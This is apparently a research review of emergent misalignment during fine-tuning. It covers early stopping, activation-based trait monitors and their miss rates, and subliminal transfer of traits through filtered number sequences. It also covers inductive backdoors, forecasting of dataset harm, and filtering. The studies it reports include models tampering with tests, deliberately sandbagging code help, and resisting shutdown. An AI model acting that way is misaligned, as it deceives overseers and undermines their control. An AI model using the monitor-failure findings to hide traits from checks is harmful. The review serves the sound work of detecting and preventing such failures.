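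With bad medical advice, by contrast, all 12 models became misaligned on the sentence test. Eleven had a safe checkpoint, but it came at step 4 or earlier, when the training loss had made on average only 39% of its eventual fall. Stopping early therefore could not separate the skill from the misalignment. Some of this early change may just be the models learning the narrow task, since bad medical advice overlaps with test categories such as human safety.

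Misalignment apparently develops faster from bad advice than from insecure code, which helps explain why Paulo and colleagues could produce strong misalignment with about 19 steps of training on bad advice. However, the models and batch sizes also differed.

Stopping early may also leave some misalignment hidden. Schreiber and Goldstein gave the models system prompts that encouraged bad behaviour, such as an instruction to be evil. With three of these prompts, the early-stopped Qwen3-235B gave misaligned completions 43 to 48% of the time, compared with 52 to 53% for the fully trained model and 21 to 27% for the secure-code model. The early-stopped DeepSeek-V3.1 was closer to its secure-code version. Under the "evil" prompt, it gave misaligned completions 45% of the time, compared with 36% for the secure-code version and 74% for the fully trained model. The last safe step therefore doesn't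 reliably show when a model first learned something harmful.

Longer training seems to make misalignment more likely. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) describes a fine-tuning method that constrains internal features associated with misalignment. The method worked for one pass through the data, but misalignment eventually returned when training continued for several passes.

### Whether a different learning schedule helps

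If a model can learn the task before it becomes misaligned, a better training procedure might reach the same loss without the misalignment. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* tested this by training Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice with different learning-rate schedules. Some schedules lowered the rate smoothly, with or without restarts, and others raised and lowered it in cycles. The smooth schedules also varied in how many of the roughly 300 training steps they spent warming up to the full rate.

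The experiment looked for pairs of runs in which one had both a lower training loss and a better alignment score than the other. The largest alignment gap among these pairs would show how much a good schedule might help. The table gives that gap, on a 100-point scale, for the full set of 320 questions about harm and for random subsets of it.

| Number of questions | Largest gap in alignment score | Correlation between loss and alignment |
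|---|---|---|
| 24 | 14.4 | 0.44 |
| 50 | 9.1 | 0.35 |
| 100 | 4.1 | 0.68 |
| 320 | 1.5 | 0.84 |

One schedule seemed much safer than another when tested on 24 questions, but the advantage almost disappeared with 320. In the larger test, lower loss correlated closely with worse alignment. Each question had 100 answers, so the large gaps in the smaller test came from having too few questions rather than too few answers per question. On 200 general user questions, the largest gap was about 4 points.

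This result may be compatible with the success of early stopping, because the two experiments measure learning differently. Schreiber and Goldstein tested whether the model wrote insecure code. A model can do that almost every time while its loss is still falling, because the loss also depends on how well it predicts the exact wording of each training answer. A model stopped at step 8 could therefore have nearly all of the skill but a higher loss and better alignment than at step 40, which would be consistent with a close link between loss and misalignment. The results would conflict only if an aligned checkpoint had a loss as low as that of a misaligned one, and neither experiment found such a checkpoint.

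Schreiber and Goldstein's result with a lower learning rate fits the same explanation. OpenAI doesn't provide intermediate checkpoints of GPT-4o, so Schreiber and Goldstein reduced the learning rate to 3% of the default. This removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance. They could not see the training loss, so the run may have ended at a higher loss.

Differences between the datasets also make the results easier to reconcile, since financial advice probably behaves more like medical advice, where early stopping failed too, than like insecure code. The schedule experiment covers only one model and one dataset. According to the slides for *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, the different schedules may all have led to much the same solution, in which case a better solution could still exist.

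### Hallucination as an early warning

Some kinds of misbehaviour may appear before others. In *Emergent Misalignment*, an ICLR workshop paper, Park, Chauhan and Liu (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and mathematical data. Each subject had normal, mildly flawed and strongly flawed versions. They saved a checkpoint every two steps, and GPT-4.1-mini scored the answers from 0 to 100 for hallucination (making up facts) and for "evil" (seeking to harm or manipulate people).

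On the flawed medical data, the hallucination score rose almost immediately and peaked at about 95, while the evil score rose later and peaked at about 40. On the mathematical data, the hallucination score climbed above 60 but the evil score stayed close to zero. Using hallucination as an early warning of a rising evil score would therefore have produced a false alarm on the mathematical data.

Park and colleagues report that hallucination came 18 to 22 checkpoints (36 to 44 steps) before malice in the medical runs. This seems inconsistent with their other figures, in which hallucination rises from step 2 and malice begins at steps 14 to 16, a gap of at most 14 steps.

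The order in which behaviors deteriorate may also depend on the test. In Schreiber and Goldstein's medical runs, alignment usually deteriorated before truthfulness, but they measured truthfulness with questions about common misconceptions, not by testing whether the model makes things up. Training on false medical claims directly teaches a model to state falsehoods, so fabrication unsurprisingly comes first when a test measures it.

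Park and colleagues suggest that the rigidity of formal reasoning prevents malice from developing in mathematics. But Villegas-Suarez and colleagues produced misalignment rates above 60% using extremely wrong mathematical answers. A better explanation may be that the errors in this dataset were too mild or the model was too small.

### Monitoring activations during training

Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, replaced most of the behavioural testing with trait directions. They chose seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), sycophancy and confidence. They found each direction in the original model, using system prompts that encouraged or discouraged the trait. At each checkpoint, they computed the average activation h on 115 neutral prompts.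 The model's movement along trait direction d is

(h_now − h_original)·d

divided by the length of h_original, so that models with larger activations are comparable. A statistical model called a random forest then predicts the misalignment rate from the seven movements and raises an alarm if the prediction is above 6%. It has to learn this relationship from earlier runs with measured misalignment rates.

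They trained one such monitor for each of four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using runs on insecure code, bad medical advice, partly harmful chat data and ordinary mathematics. They then tested the monitors on 468 checkpoints from runs on three other datasets. The table compares the seven traits with other inputs to the monitor. "Missed" is the share of misaligned checkpoints for which the monitor raised no alarm, and the AUC here measures how well the monitor separates misaligned checkpoints from safe ones.

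| Input to the monitor | Missed | False alarms | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movement along seven traits | 1.8% | 2.0% | 0.989 |
| Movement along an "evil" direction | 3.7% | 25.5% | 0.939 |
| Main components of the activation shift | 18.0% | 2.0% | 0.957 |
| Total size of the activation shift | 24.0% | 2.0% | 0.959 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 31.8% | 19.9% | 0.873 |
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% | 0.763 |

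The seven-trait monitor missed 4 of 217 misaligned checkpoints (1.8%) and raised false alarms on 5 of 251 safe ones (2.0%). All five false alarms came in runs that later became misaligned. Replacing the traits with seven unrelated ones, such as humour and formality, raised the share of missed checkpoints to 36.9%, so the choice of traits matters. The choice of statistical model also matters, since a simpler linear model using the same seven trait movements missed 16.6% of misaligned checkpoints and raised false alarms on 21.1% of safe ones.

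Training loss did poorly here even though it tracks misalignment within a run, probably because losses are hard to compare across datasets. A low loss on predictable mathematics may have very different consequences from a low loss on financial advice, and a monitor given only the loss can't distinguish the two.

The labels in this test are noisy. Each checkpoint answered 72 questions once, so four or five misaligned answers were enough to put it over the 6% threshold, where the standard error is about 2.8 percentage points. Checkpoints close to the threshold could easily have been mislabeled, but the strong overall result suggests that most were not close.

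In a separate experiment, Nghiem and colleagues tested whether the monitor was only detecting that training had changed the model. They fine-tuned on dangerous advice about extreme sports, and then on harmless answers to the same prompts. For Llama, the harmless training moved the model 72% as far as the dangerous training, but the monitor predicted only 21% as much misalignment, so the direction of movement evidently provides information that its size does not. Across all four models, the monitor missed 6.2% of misaligned checkpoints and gave false alarms on 0.9% of safe ones.

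The monitor gives little advance warning. In 24 runs that became misaligned, it flagged misalignment before the behavioural test did in 4, at the same checkpoint in 16, and later in 4. Its advantage is that each reading takes only 115 forward passes and needs no judge.

It also needs a lot of calibration data. Each model's data came from 156 checkpoints, which required generating and scoring about 11,000 answers. A monitor built from the smaller models missed every misaligned checkpoint of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, although recalibrating on that model reduced the share missed to 16.4%. Monitors calibrated on LoRA runs missed about a fifth of the misaligned checkpoints when training changed all the weights. They failed on models that were already misaligned at the start. The monitors missed 68% of misaligned checkpoints when the calibration data included no dangerous dataset that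 reliably caused misalignment in all four models.

### Small doses of bad data

Activations may be most useful when there is too little bad data for test questions to reveal misalignment. The "toxic persona" feature that Wang and colleagues tracked responded when either insecure code or wrong health advice made up 5% of the fine-tuning data, which was too little to raise the misalignment score. The feature also perfectly separated misaligned from aligned models among the fine-tuned models they compared.

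An active feature is worth taking seriously even when the behavioural score is zero, though it doesn't establish that a model will misbehave. Wang and colleagues also trained GPT-4o to cheat on programming tasks by tampering with the tests. The model scored 0% on their main misalignment questions, but the toxic persona feature was more active than normal, and further tests found more deception. Dubiński and colleagues' models trained on data with 5% insecure code likewise passed the standard questions but misbehaved under a suitable system prompt.

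The low-dose result compares finished models trained on different mixtures, so it doesn't show that activations change before behaviour within a single run. Nghiem and colleagues' timing figures suggest that the two often change together. A persona feature could therefore help a developer detect that a finished model had trained on a little bad data, but give them little time to intervene during training.

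The feature's activation on test prompts also doesn't identify the bad data because, like a misalignment rate, it measures the effect of the whole dataset. If 5% of 6,000 examples are bad, researchers would still have to score the examples to find those 300, for instance with the projection difference.

### From a change in behaviour to the examples before it

If one checkpoint is safe and the next is misaligned, the examples the model trained on in between seem the most likely cause. A record of which examples were in each batch would identify them. With a batch size of 128 and a checkpoint every five steps, this would reduce 5,400 candidates to 640.

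Shuffling makes this much less informative. Training normally draws each batch at random, so every interval contains roughly the same mixture as the full dataset. If 10% of the examples are harmful, an interval of 640 will contain about 64 of them, usually between 57 and 71. The interval in which the model changes will therefore have hardly a different mix of examples from the others. If every example is insecure code, the interval only shows that the model has seen enough of it by that point.

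Effects that build up during training create another problem. Suppose each example pushes the model towards misalignment by one unit, and misaligned answers appear once the total reaches 3,000. The 640 examples just before that point contributed no more than the first 640. With a different shuffle, the model would become misaligned at the same step, but the search would identify different examples.

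The behaviour may also change later than the weights. *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (2026) summarises two experiments on this. Turner and colleagues found that very small LoRA adapters learn a direction for misalignment within a narrow window of steps. Arnold and Lörch found that behaviour changes substantially later than the peak in gradient size. The examples in the batches around that peak might be the important ones, and an investigator who looked only at the last interval before the bad answers would miss them. Sampling error can delay detection further, since a small rise in the misalignment rate may go unnoticed for several checkpoints.

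Schreiber and Goldstein had a version of this problem with GPT-4o. They had no access to checkpoints, so they tried fine-tuning on successive slices of the data, such as the first 100 examples and then the next 100. Small slices produced no measurable change, and large ones skipped over the transition. They were looking for a safe stopping point, but anyone trying to locate harmful examples would have the same difficulty.

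A better test would restart training from the last safe checkpoint, with the saved optimiser state. Researchers could first repeat the interval with other examples drawn at random from the dataset. If the model still became misaligned, the misalignment didn't depend on the original 640 examples. If it didn't, they could restore the original examples one group at a time and see which group brought the misalignment back. Each repetition would take five steps instead of 43, so they could run enough of them to average out the noise. Measuring activations might reveal smaller differences than asking the model questions. But even a positive result would apply only to a model already close to misalignment, and would not show how much earlier examples had contributed to bringing it there.

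Training on each suspect group in a separate block would make the groups easier to tell apart, but it would also change what the model learns. Wang and colleagues' misaligned GPT-4o became almost fully aligned again after about 35 small batches of correct answers, so a block of harmless examples at the end could hide the effect of harmful ones at the beginning. Researchers would have to test the model after every block and repeat the experiment with the blocks in different orders.

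## Datasets whose harm lies in no single example

Retraining without a suspect group can reveal a cause only if some groups contribute more than others. In several recent experiments, training on harmless-looking examples changed a model's behaviour far outside their subject, and no single example hinted at the result. Per-example scores may reveal little in such cases, so some researchers have tried evaluating the dataset as a whole.

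### Old bird names and a new persona

In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (December 2025), Betley, Cocola and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 208 examples of naming a bird species, using names that were current in the 19th century but are not used today. After three epochs, the model behaved as if it lived in the 19th century, even on questions unrelated to birds. It answered that the US had 38 states and cited the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention. Another model, trained to name only Israeli foods when asked for a dish, gave partisan pro-Israel answers to political questions. Features related to Israel in general became more active in that model, but features for Israeli food did not.

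A third dataset consisted of harmless personal details, such as a taste for Wagner. Each detail fits many people, but together they match Hitler's biography. The fine-tuned model took on a Hitler persona and became broadly misaligned. A content filter that reads one example at a time would probably flag few of these examples, although the team did not test any filters.

Their explanation is Bayesian:

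P(persona | data) ∝ P(data | persona) × P(persona)

A modern assistant would almost never give only archaic bird names, so the data is evidence for a 19th-century persona. But a persona that is old-fashioned only about birds would fit the data equally well, with the same training loss. Betley and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning favours the broad persona because it is simpler. The model was trained on text by many 19th-century authors, but probably by none who were modern on every subject except birds. They offer this explanation after the fact, and it doesn't predict the effect of a new dataset.

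### Why scores for single examples can miss the total effect

In a simplified version of this account, suppose the log-odds of adopting a harmful persona, ln(P/(1 − P)), start at −6 and rise by 1 for each matching fact in the training data.

| Matching facts | Log-odds | Probability of the persona |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6 | 0.25% |
| 1 | −5 | 0.67% |
| 6 | 0 | 50% |
| 11 | 5 | 99.33% |
| 12 | 6 | 99.75% |

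The twelve facts together raise the probability by 99.5 percentage points. But adding one fact to an empty dataset raises it by only 0.42 points, and removing one from the full dataset lowers it by the same amount. Twelve such scores add up to about 5 points, a twentieth of the real effect. Removing the most influential bad advice had a similar-looking result. The misalignment rate hardly fell, although 5% of the examples could produce the full rate.

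In this example, measuring the effect in log-odds solves the problem, because each fact then contributes exactly 1. No change of scale helps if the behaviour depends on combining different contributions from different examples. Suppose training on example A moves one weight from 0 to 1, training on example B moves a second weight from 0 to 1, and the strength of the harmful behaviour is the product of the two weights. Either example alone has no effect, but together they produce a strength of 1. At the original weights, the product has a slope of zero in both directions, so both influence scores are 0. At the final weights, both scores are 1. Each score then correctly predicts the effect of removing that example alone, but their sum is twice the effect of removing both.

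Researchers could look for such interactions by removing examples in pairs, but 6,000 examples form about 18 million pairs. Removing groups is more practical, provided interacting examples are in the same group. Clustering examples by the similarity of their loss curves would not guarantee this.

### A jump that the training loss did not show

In another experiment, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to act as different US presidents in response to different codes, then tested it on codes for presidents it had not seen in training. In the successful runs, accuracy on these held-out presidents jumped from chance to perfect during the second epoch, with no corresponding change in the training loss. With other random seeds, the model never learned to handle the held-out presidents.

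A model can fit the training examples by memorising each code or by learning the rule that connects codes to presidents. If both solutions predict the training responses equally well, the model can switch from one to the other without changing the loss on any training example, so loss curves might look the same in a run that generalised and a run that did not. Individual losses could still move in opposite directions at the jump, and a smooth average would hide this.

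The theory of Lee and colleagues suggests the same, because it relates an example's influence during a transition to how much its loss differs between the old and new solutions. If that difference is close to zero for every training example, none of them stands out. The loss on held-out examples would reveal the jump, but in emergent misalignment the equivalent of a held-out president is a misaligned answer, which the developer would need to have in advance.

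The failed seeds also show that the data alone doesn't determine the outcome. The starting model matters too. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026), the same insecure-code fine-tuning made some pretraining checkpoints more misaligned and others slightly safer, and the direction of the effect changed repeatedly over the course of pretraining. Labeling an insecure-code example "harmful" is therefore incomplete unless the label specifies the starting model.

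### Traits passed on through numbers

In the bird-name data, a reader can at least see that the names are old, but the data in subliminal learning lacks even that clue. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned a "student" model on number sequences written by a "teacher" model with some trait. When the teacher preferred owls, the student named the owl as its favourite animal in over 60% of its answers, up from 12%.

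Misalignment spread from teacher to student in the same way. A GPT-4.1 teacher that had become misaligned through training on insecure code wrote number sequences, and the team removed any that contained numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The student trained on the remaining sequences gave misaligned answers almost 10% of the time, while students of teachers trained on secure or educational code stayed below 1%. The team also tried worked solutions to school mathematics problems, keeping only solutions that reached the correct answer and that a judge model found harmless. The misalignment rate was still about 8%.

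Cloud and colleagues looked for the trait in the data by reading the most frequent outputs, asking a judge model, and putting the examples in a model's prompt instead of training on them. None of these methods reliably revealed it. The trait mostly failed to transfer when the teacher and student came from different base models, which suggests the signal isn't in the meaning of the numbers.

They also prove that a student starting from the same weights as its teacher will tend to follow it. The argument is short for squared error. Let Δ_T be a small change in the teacher's weights, and let J contain the slopes of the model's outputs on some input with respect to its weights. The teacher's outputs on that input have then changed by about JΔ_T. If the student takes one step towards matching them, its weights move by

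Δ_S = α JᵀJΔ_T, so Δ_S·Δ_T = α‖JΔ_T‖² ≥ 0

where α is a positive step size. The student therefore never moves against the teacher's change, whatever the input is. A student with different starting weights has a different J, and the guarantee no longer holds. The theorem covers only one small step, whereas the students in the experiments trained for ten epochs.

Researchers dispute how general the effect is. The title of *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to LoRA, a fine-tuning method. This explanation is hard to check for the GPT models because OpenAI doesn't publish the details of its fine-tuning procedure.

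Cloud and colleagues suggest that subliminal learning may partly explain some earlier cases of emergent misalignment, with models learning from hidden patterns in model-written data as well as from its meaning. If so, searching for the most harmful-looking examples would miss part of the cause.

### Weak correlations that add up

Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, offer a more general account, which they presented at ICML 2026. It treats a model as a table of log-probabilities, with a row for each system prompt s and a column for each pair of a user prompt p and a response r. The central hypothesis is that a much smaller set of numbers can approximate this enormous table:

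log P(r | s, p) ≈ φ(s)·ψ(p, r)

Here φ and ψ turn text into vectors with roughly 10,000 entries. Earlier measurements on several language models support the approximation.

A behaviour then corresponds to a direction. If s is "You really love owls" and ∅ is an empty system prompt, the direction is v = φ(s) − φ(∅). The product v·ψ(p, r) estimates how much the owl prompt raises the log-probability of a response. Lecture notes of the same title by Syla and Li (2026) derive what happens in fine-tuning, which raises the sum of the log-probabilities of the training responses:

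Σ log P(r_i | p_i) ≈ φ(∅)·Σ ψ(p_i, r_i)

If fine-tuning mainly changes φ(∅) and leaves ψ unchanged, it moves φ(∅) towards the sum of the example vectors. When that sum points partly along v, the model starts to behave as if it had received the owl prompt.

A dataset can have a clear total effect along v even when each of its examples is hard to tell from a neutral one. Suppose the projections of its examples on v average 0.05 with a standard deviation of 1, while those of a neutral dataset average 0 with the same standard deviation. Only 52% of the first dataset's examples have a positive projection, and the AUC for telling its examples from neutral ones is 0.514, barely above chance. But over 10,000 independent examples, the projections add up to about 500, with a standard deviation of 100, so the sum is about five standard deviations above zero.

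In this account, unlike in the persona example, the contributions add up, but each one is too small to distinguish from noise, and adding them up requires knowing which direction to measure. Aden-Ali and colleagues tested the account by training models on subsets of ordinary preference data, in which each prompt has a preferred and a rejected response. Depending on the subset, the trained models favoured a particular animal, replied in a language absent from the data, or took on an evil persona.

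These effects carried over to other model families, which fits the assumption that different models share similar example vectors ψ. That assumption also implies that number sequences should carry traits between models, but Cloud and colleagues found that they mostly do not. The account is therefore better at explaining how weak signals accumulate than which models will pick them up.

### Transfer by task more than by topic

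In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) give developers who see bad medical answers a reason to check other data as well as medical data. They paired each of three topics (medicine, finance and sports) with each of four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarising), fine-tuned a model on harmful responses from one combination, and tested it on all twelve.

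Misalignment was usually highest when the test used the same task as the training data, and changing the topic made less difference. Misalignment also transferred strongly between advice and tutoring, perhaps because both tell the user directly what to do. The team found the same pattern in an artificial language where they could vary the similarity of tasks and topics separately. There, misalignment also spread further from tasks the model had learned well, although this comparison covers only six tasks.

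So harmful financial advice may be more likely than harmful summaries of medical texts to cause bad medical advice. A search by topic could miss the financial advice, and so could one that uses reference answers from only one task.

Askin and colleagues also separated the teacher's role from that of the training text. In one experiment, they trained a student to match the teacher's next-token probabilities on responses that sometimes came from a different model. The table shows the student's misalignment rate (%) on two kinds of question.

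| Teacher misaligned on | Writer of the responses misaligned on | Medical tutoring | Financial tutoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical tutoring | Medical tutoring | 65.2 | 45.2 |
| Medical tutoring | Sports summaries | 61.5 | 42.8 |
| Sports summaries | Medical tutoring | 5.0 | 5.8 |
| Sports summaries | Sports summaries | 8.5 | 10.5 |

The teacher largely determined where the student became misaligned, and the source of the text made little difference. The prompts, however, affected how much misalignment passed to the student. When Llama 3.1 8B students trained on their teachers' written responses, the average misalignment rate was 57.6% with prompts on a wide range of subjects and 25.6% with mathematics problems, compared with 6.7% for the original model.

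Misalignment also spread when the student wrote the training responses and the teacher only supplied probabilities for them. Filtering out the student's misaligned responses before each update didn't reduce the effect. This left no harmful response to find, because the harm comes from the teacher's probabilities. Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't use a teacher's probabilities, so its training text matters more.

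### Forecasting misalignment from the whole dataset

If the effect comes from the dataset as a whole, a developer could try to predict it from all the data before training. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark for this with 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 failure modes, such as deception and sycophancy. Each question is whether fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset will increase a given failure mode.

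The test used the five most capable models and nine datasets, none of which had appeared in the forecaster's training data. The answers came from fine-tuning the models and giving them 200 multiple-choice questions per failure mode, each with one misaligned option. An increase in misaligned choices counted only if it was statistically significant and larger than the changes harmless training normally caused in the same model.

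When simply asked for a probability, leading models were poor at predicting which increases would occur, with AUCs of 0.48 to 0.65. Models forecasting their own behaviour scored 0.448. Showing forecasters what the same data had done to weaker models raised the AUC to 0.72–0.76.

The best method, with an AUC of 0.801, divides the problem into four signals:

- how often the failure mode appeared in earlier fine-tuning runs
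- how coherently the dataset pushes a model towards that failure mode, as scored by a model that reads the data
- the highest such score for any failure mode, as a measure of how broadly the dataset might corrupt a model
- how often the target model already picks the misaligned option

A logistic regression combines them. It forecasts a probability of about 12% for an average case, and about 48% if both scores from reading the dataset are one standard deviation above average.

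The table shows how much it helps to read the data. The last column compares questions only with others about the same failure mode, which is closer to the choice a developer faces when screening a dataset.

| Signals used | AUC overall | AUC within a failure mode |
|---|---|---|
| Past frequency of the failure mode | 0.713 | 0.500 |
| Past frequency and the model's existing tendency | 0.736 | 0.700 |
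| All four | 0.797 | 0.792 |

The value in the last row is slightly below 0.801 because this version trained on less data. Reading the dataset clearly helps, but it adds nothing when comparing forecasts about the same dataset. Chen and colleagues accept that their method mainly estimates how hazardous a dataset is and gives little information about how a particular model will respond.

The 426 test questions provide less evidence than 426 independent questions would, because six of the nine test datasets are versions of UltraChat, a collection of ordinary conversations, some with sycophantic answers mixed in. The published error bars were calculated as if the questions were independent, so they probably understate the uncertainty. When the team repeated the test with 200 random splits of the models and datasets, the AUC ranged from 0.71 to 0.90.

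### Removing flagged examples from UltraChat

A good forecast about a dataset may not identify the examples to remove. To test this, Chen and colleagues gave the forecasts to a classifier, which removed 244 of 1,000 UltraChat conversations, all of which had already passed OpenAI's moderation filter. The table shows how much fine-tuning raised the rate of misaligned choices, in percentage points averaged over 15 failure modes.

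| Model | Nothing removed | 244 flagged removed | 244 random removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2.05 | 0.92 | 4.08 |
| Nemotron 3 Super 120B | 1.30 | 1.04 | 1.71 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.28 | 1.17 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.02 or less | 0.02 or less | 0.02 or less |

Removing the flagged conversations helped the first two models more than random removal did. For GPT-4.1, random removal worked better, and repeating the selection with a second forecaster gave the same ranking. Most of the differences are very small. The large increase after random removal on Qwen3.5-4B is hard to explain by the loss of useful data alone and may partly reflect variation between training runs.

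Filtering showed no clear benefit in open-ended conversations. An auditing model held 1,500 conversations of up to 30 turns with each version of GPT-4.1, and a judge rated the version's behaviour from 1 to 10 for how concerning it was. Compared with the original model, the score rose by 0.13 without filtering and by 0.09 after removing the flagged training conversations, a difference well within the margin of error. When conversations were limited to ten turns, the filtered version was no better.

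Filtering worked better when harmful examples made up more of the data. When 10% of the data was sycophantic business advice, filtering cut the added misalignment by 26% on Qwen3.5-4B and 59% on Nemotron. The classifier still missed most examples of sandbagging, in which the assistant deliberately gives poor help with code. In a labelled mixture, it caught 2% of these examples without the forecasts and 21% with them. A single weak answer looks much like an honest failure, and the pattern is visible only across many answers.

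### How well judges predict surprising effects

Ye and colleagues offer a harder test, with 6,575 small datasets that look ordinary but are each intended to change one of eight behaviours. When asked which behaviour a dataset changed, machine-learning researchers were right 63% of the time and a leading model 86%, but many datasets changed several behaviours, and naming any of them counted as correct. When only the intended behaviour counted, the researchers were right 21% of the time and the model 57%, compared with 12.5% for random guessing.

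Even the model's lenient score depends heavily on one answer. When the model missed the intended behaviour, it usually gave resistance to being shut down as its answer, which 67% of the datasets in the study happened to cause. Larger models were not reliably better at the task.

The model in that study, GPT-5.6 Sol, did no better than chance when Chen and colleagues asked it directly for forecasts. Chen and colleagues, however, asked whether a particular effect would occur in a particular model, whereas Ye and colleagues told the judges that each dataset had an effect and asked which of eight it was. A judge may recognise which effect a dataset encourages without knowing whether its influence is strong enough to produce that effect.

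Most of the side effects were not specific to one model. The intended effect appeared in all five other models tested for 72% of the datasets, but for only 53% of those whose effect no judge model had guessed. Some effects disappeared when Ye and colleagues trained on the same data again, so even a perfect judge could predict only how likely an effect was.

Chen and colleagues named a failure mode in every question, and the researchers in the other study had eight behaviours to choose from. A developer worried about an unexpected effect would not know which behaviours to name or list. When Ye and colleagues gave a leading model no list, it suggested four possible side effects for each dataset, and for 19% of the datasets none of them matched the intended behaviour. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes SALVE, a method that searches for a system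 prompt under which a model best predicts the data. In terms of the log-linear account, it looks for the behaviour whose direction best matches the sum of all the examples. SALVE detected the hidden trait in preference data selected to transmit sycophancy or misalignment, and it almost always returned generic prompts for randomly chosen preference data.

That test suits the method well because the selection used a system prompt describing the trait, so a short description of the hidden signal was sure to exist. Insecure code would be a harder case. The prompt that best predicts it might be "write code with security holes", which describes the data accurately but doesn't indicate that a model trained on it will also recommend violence.
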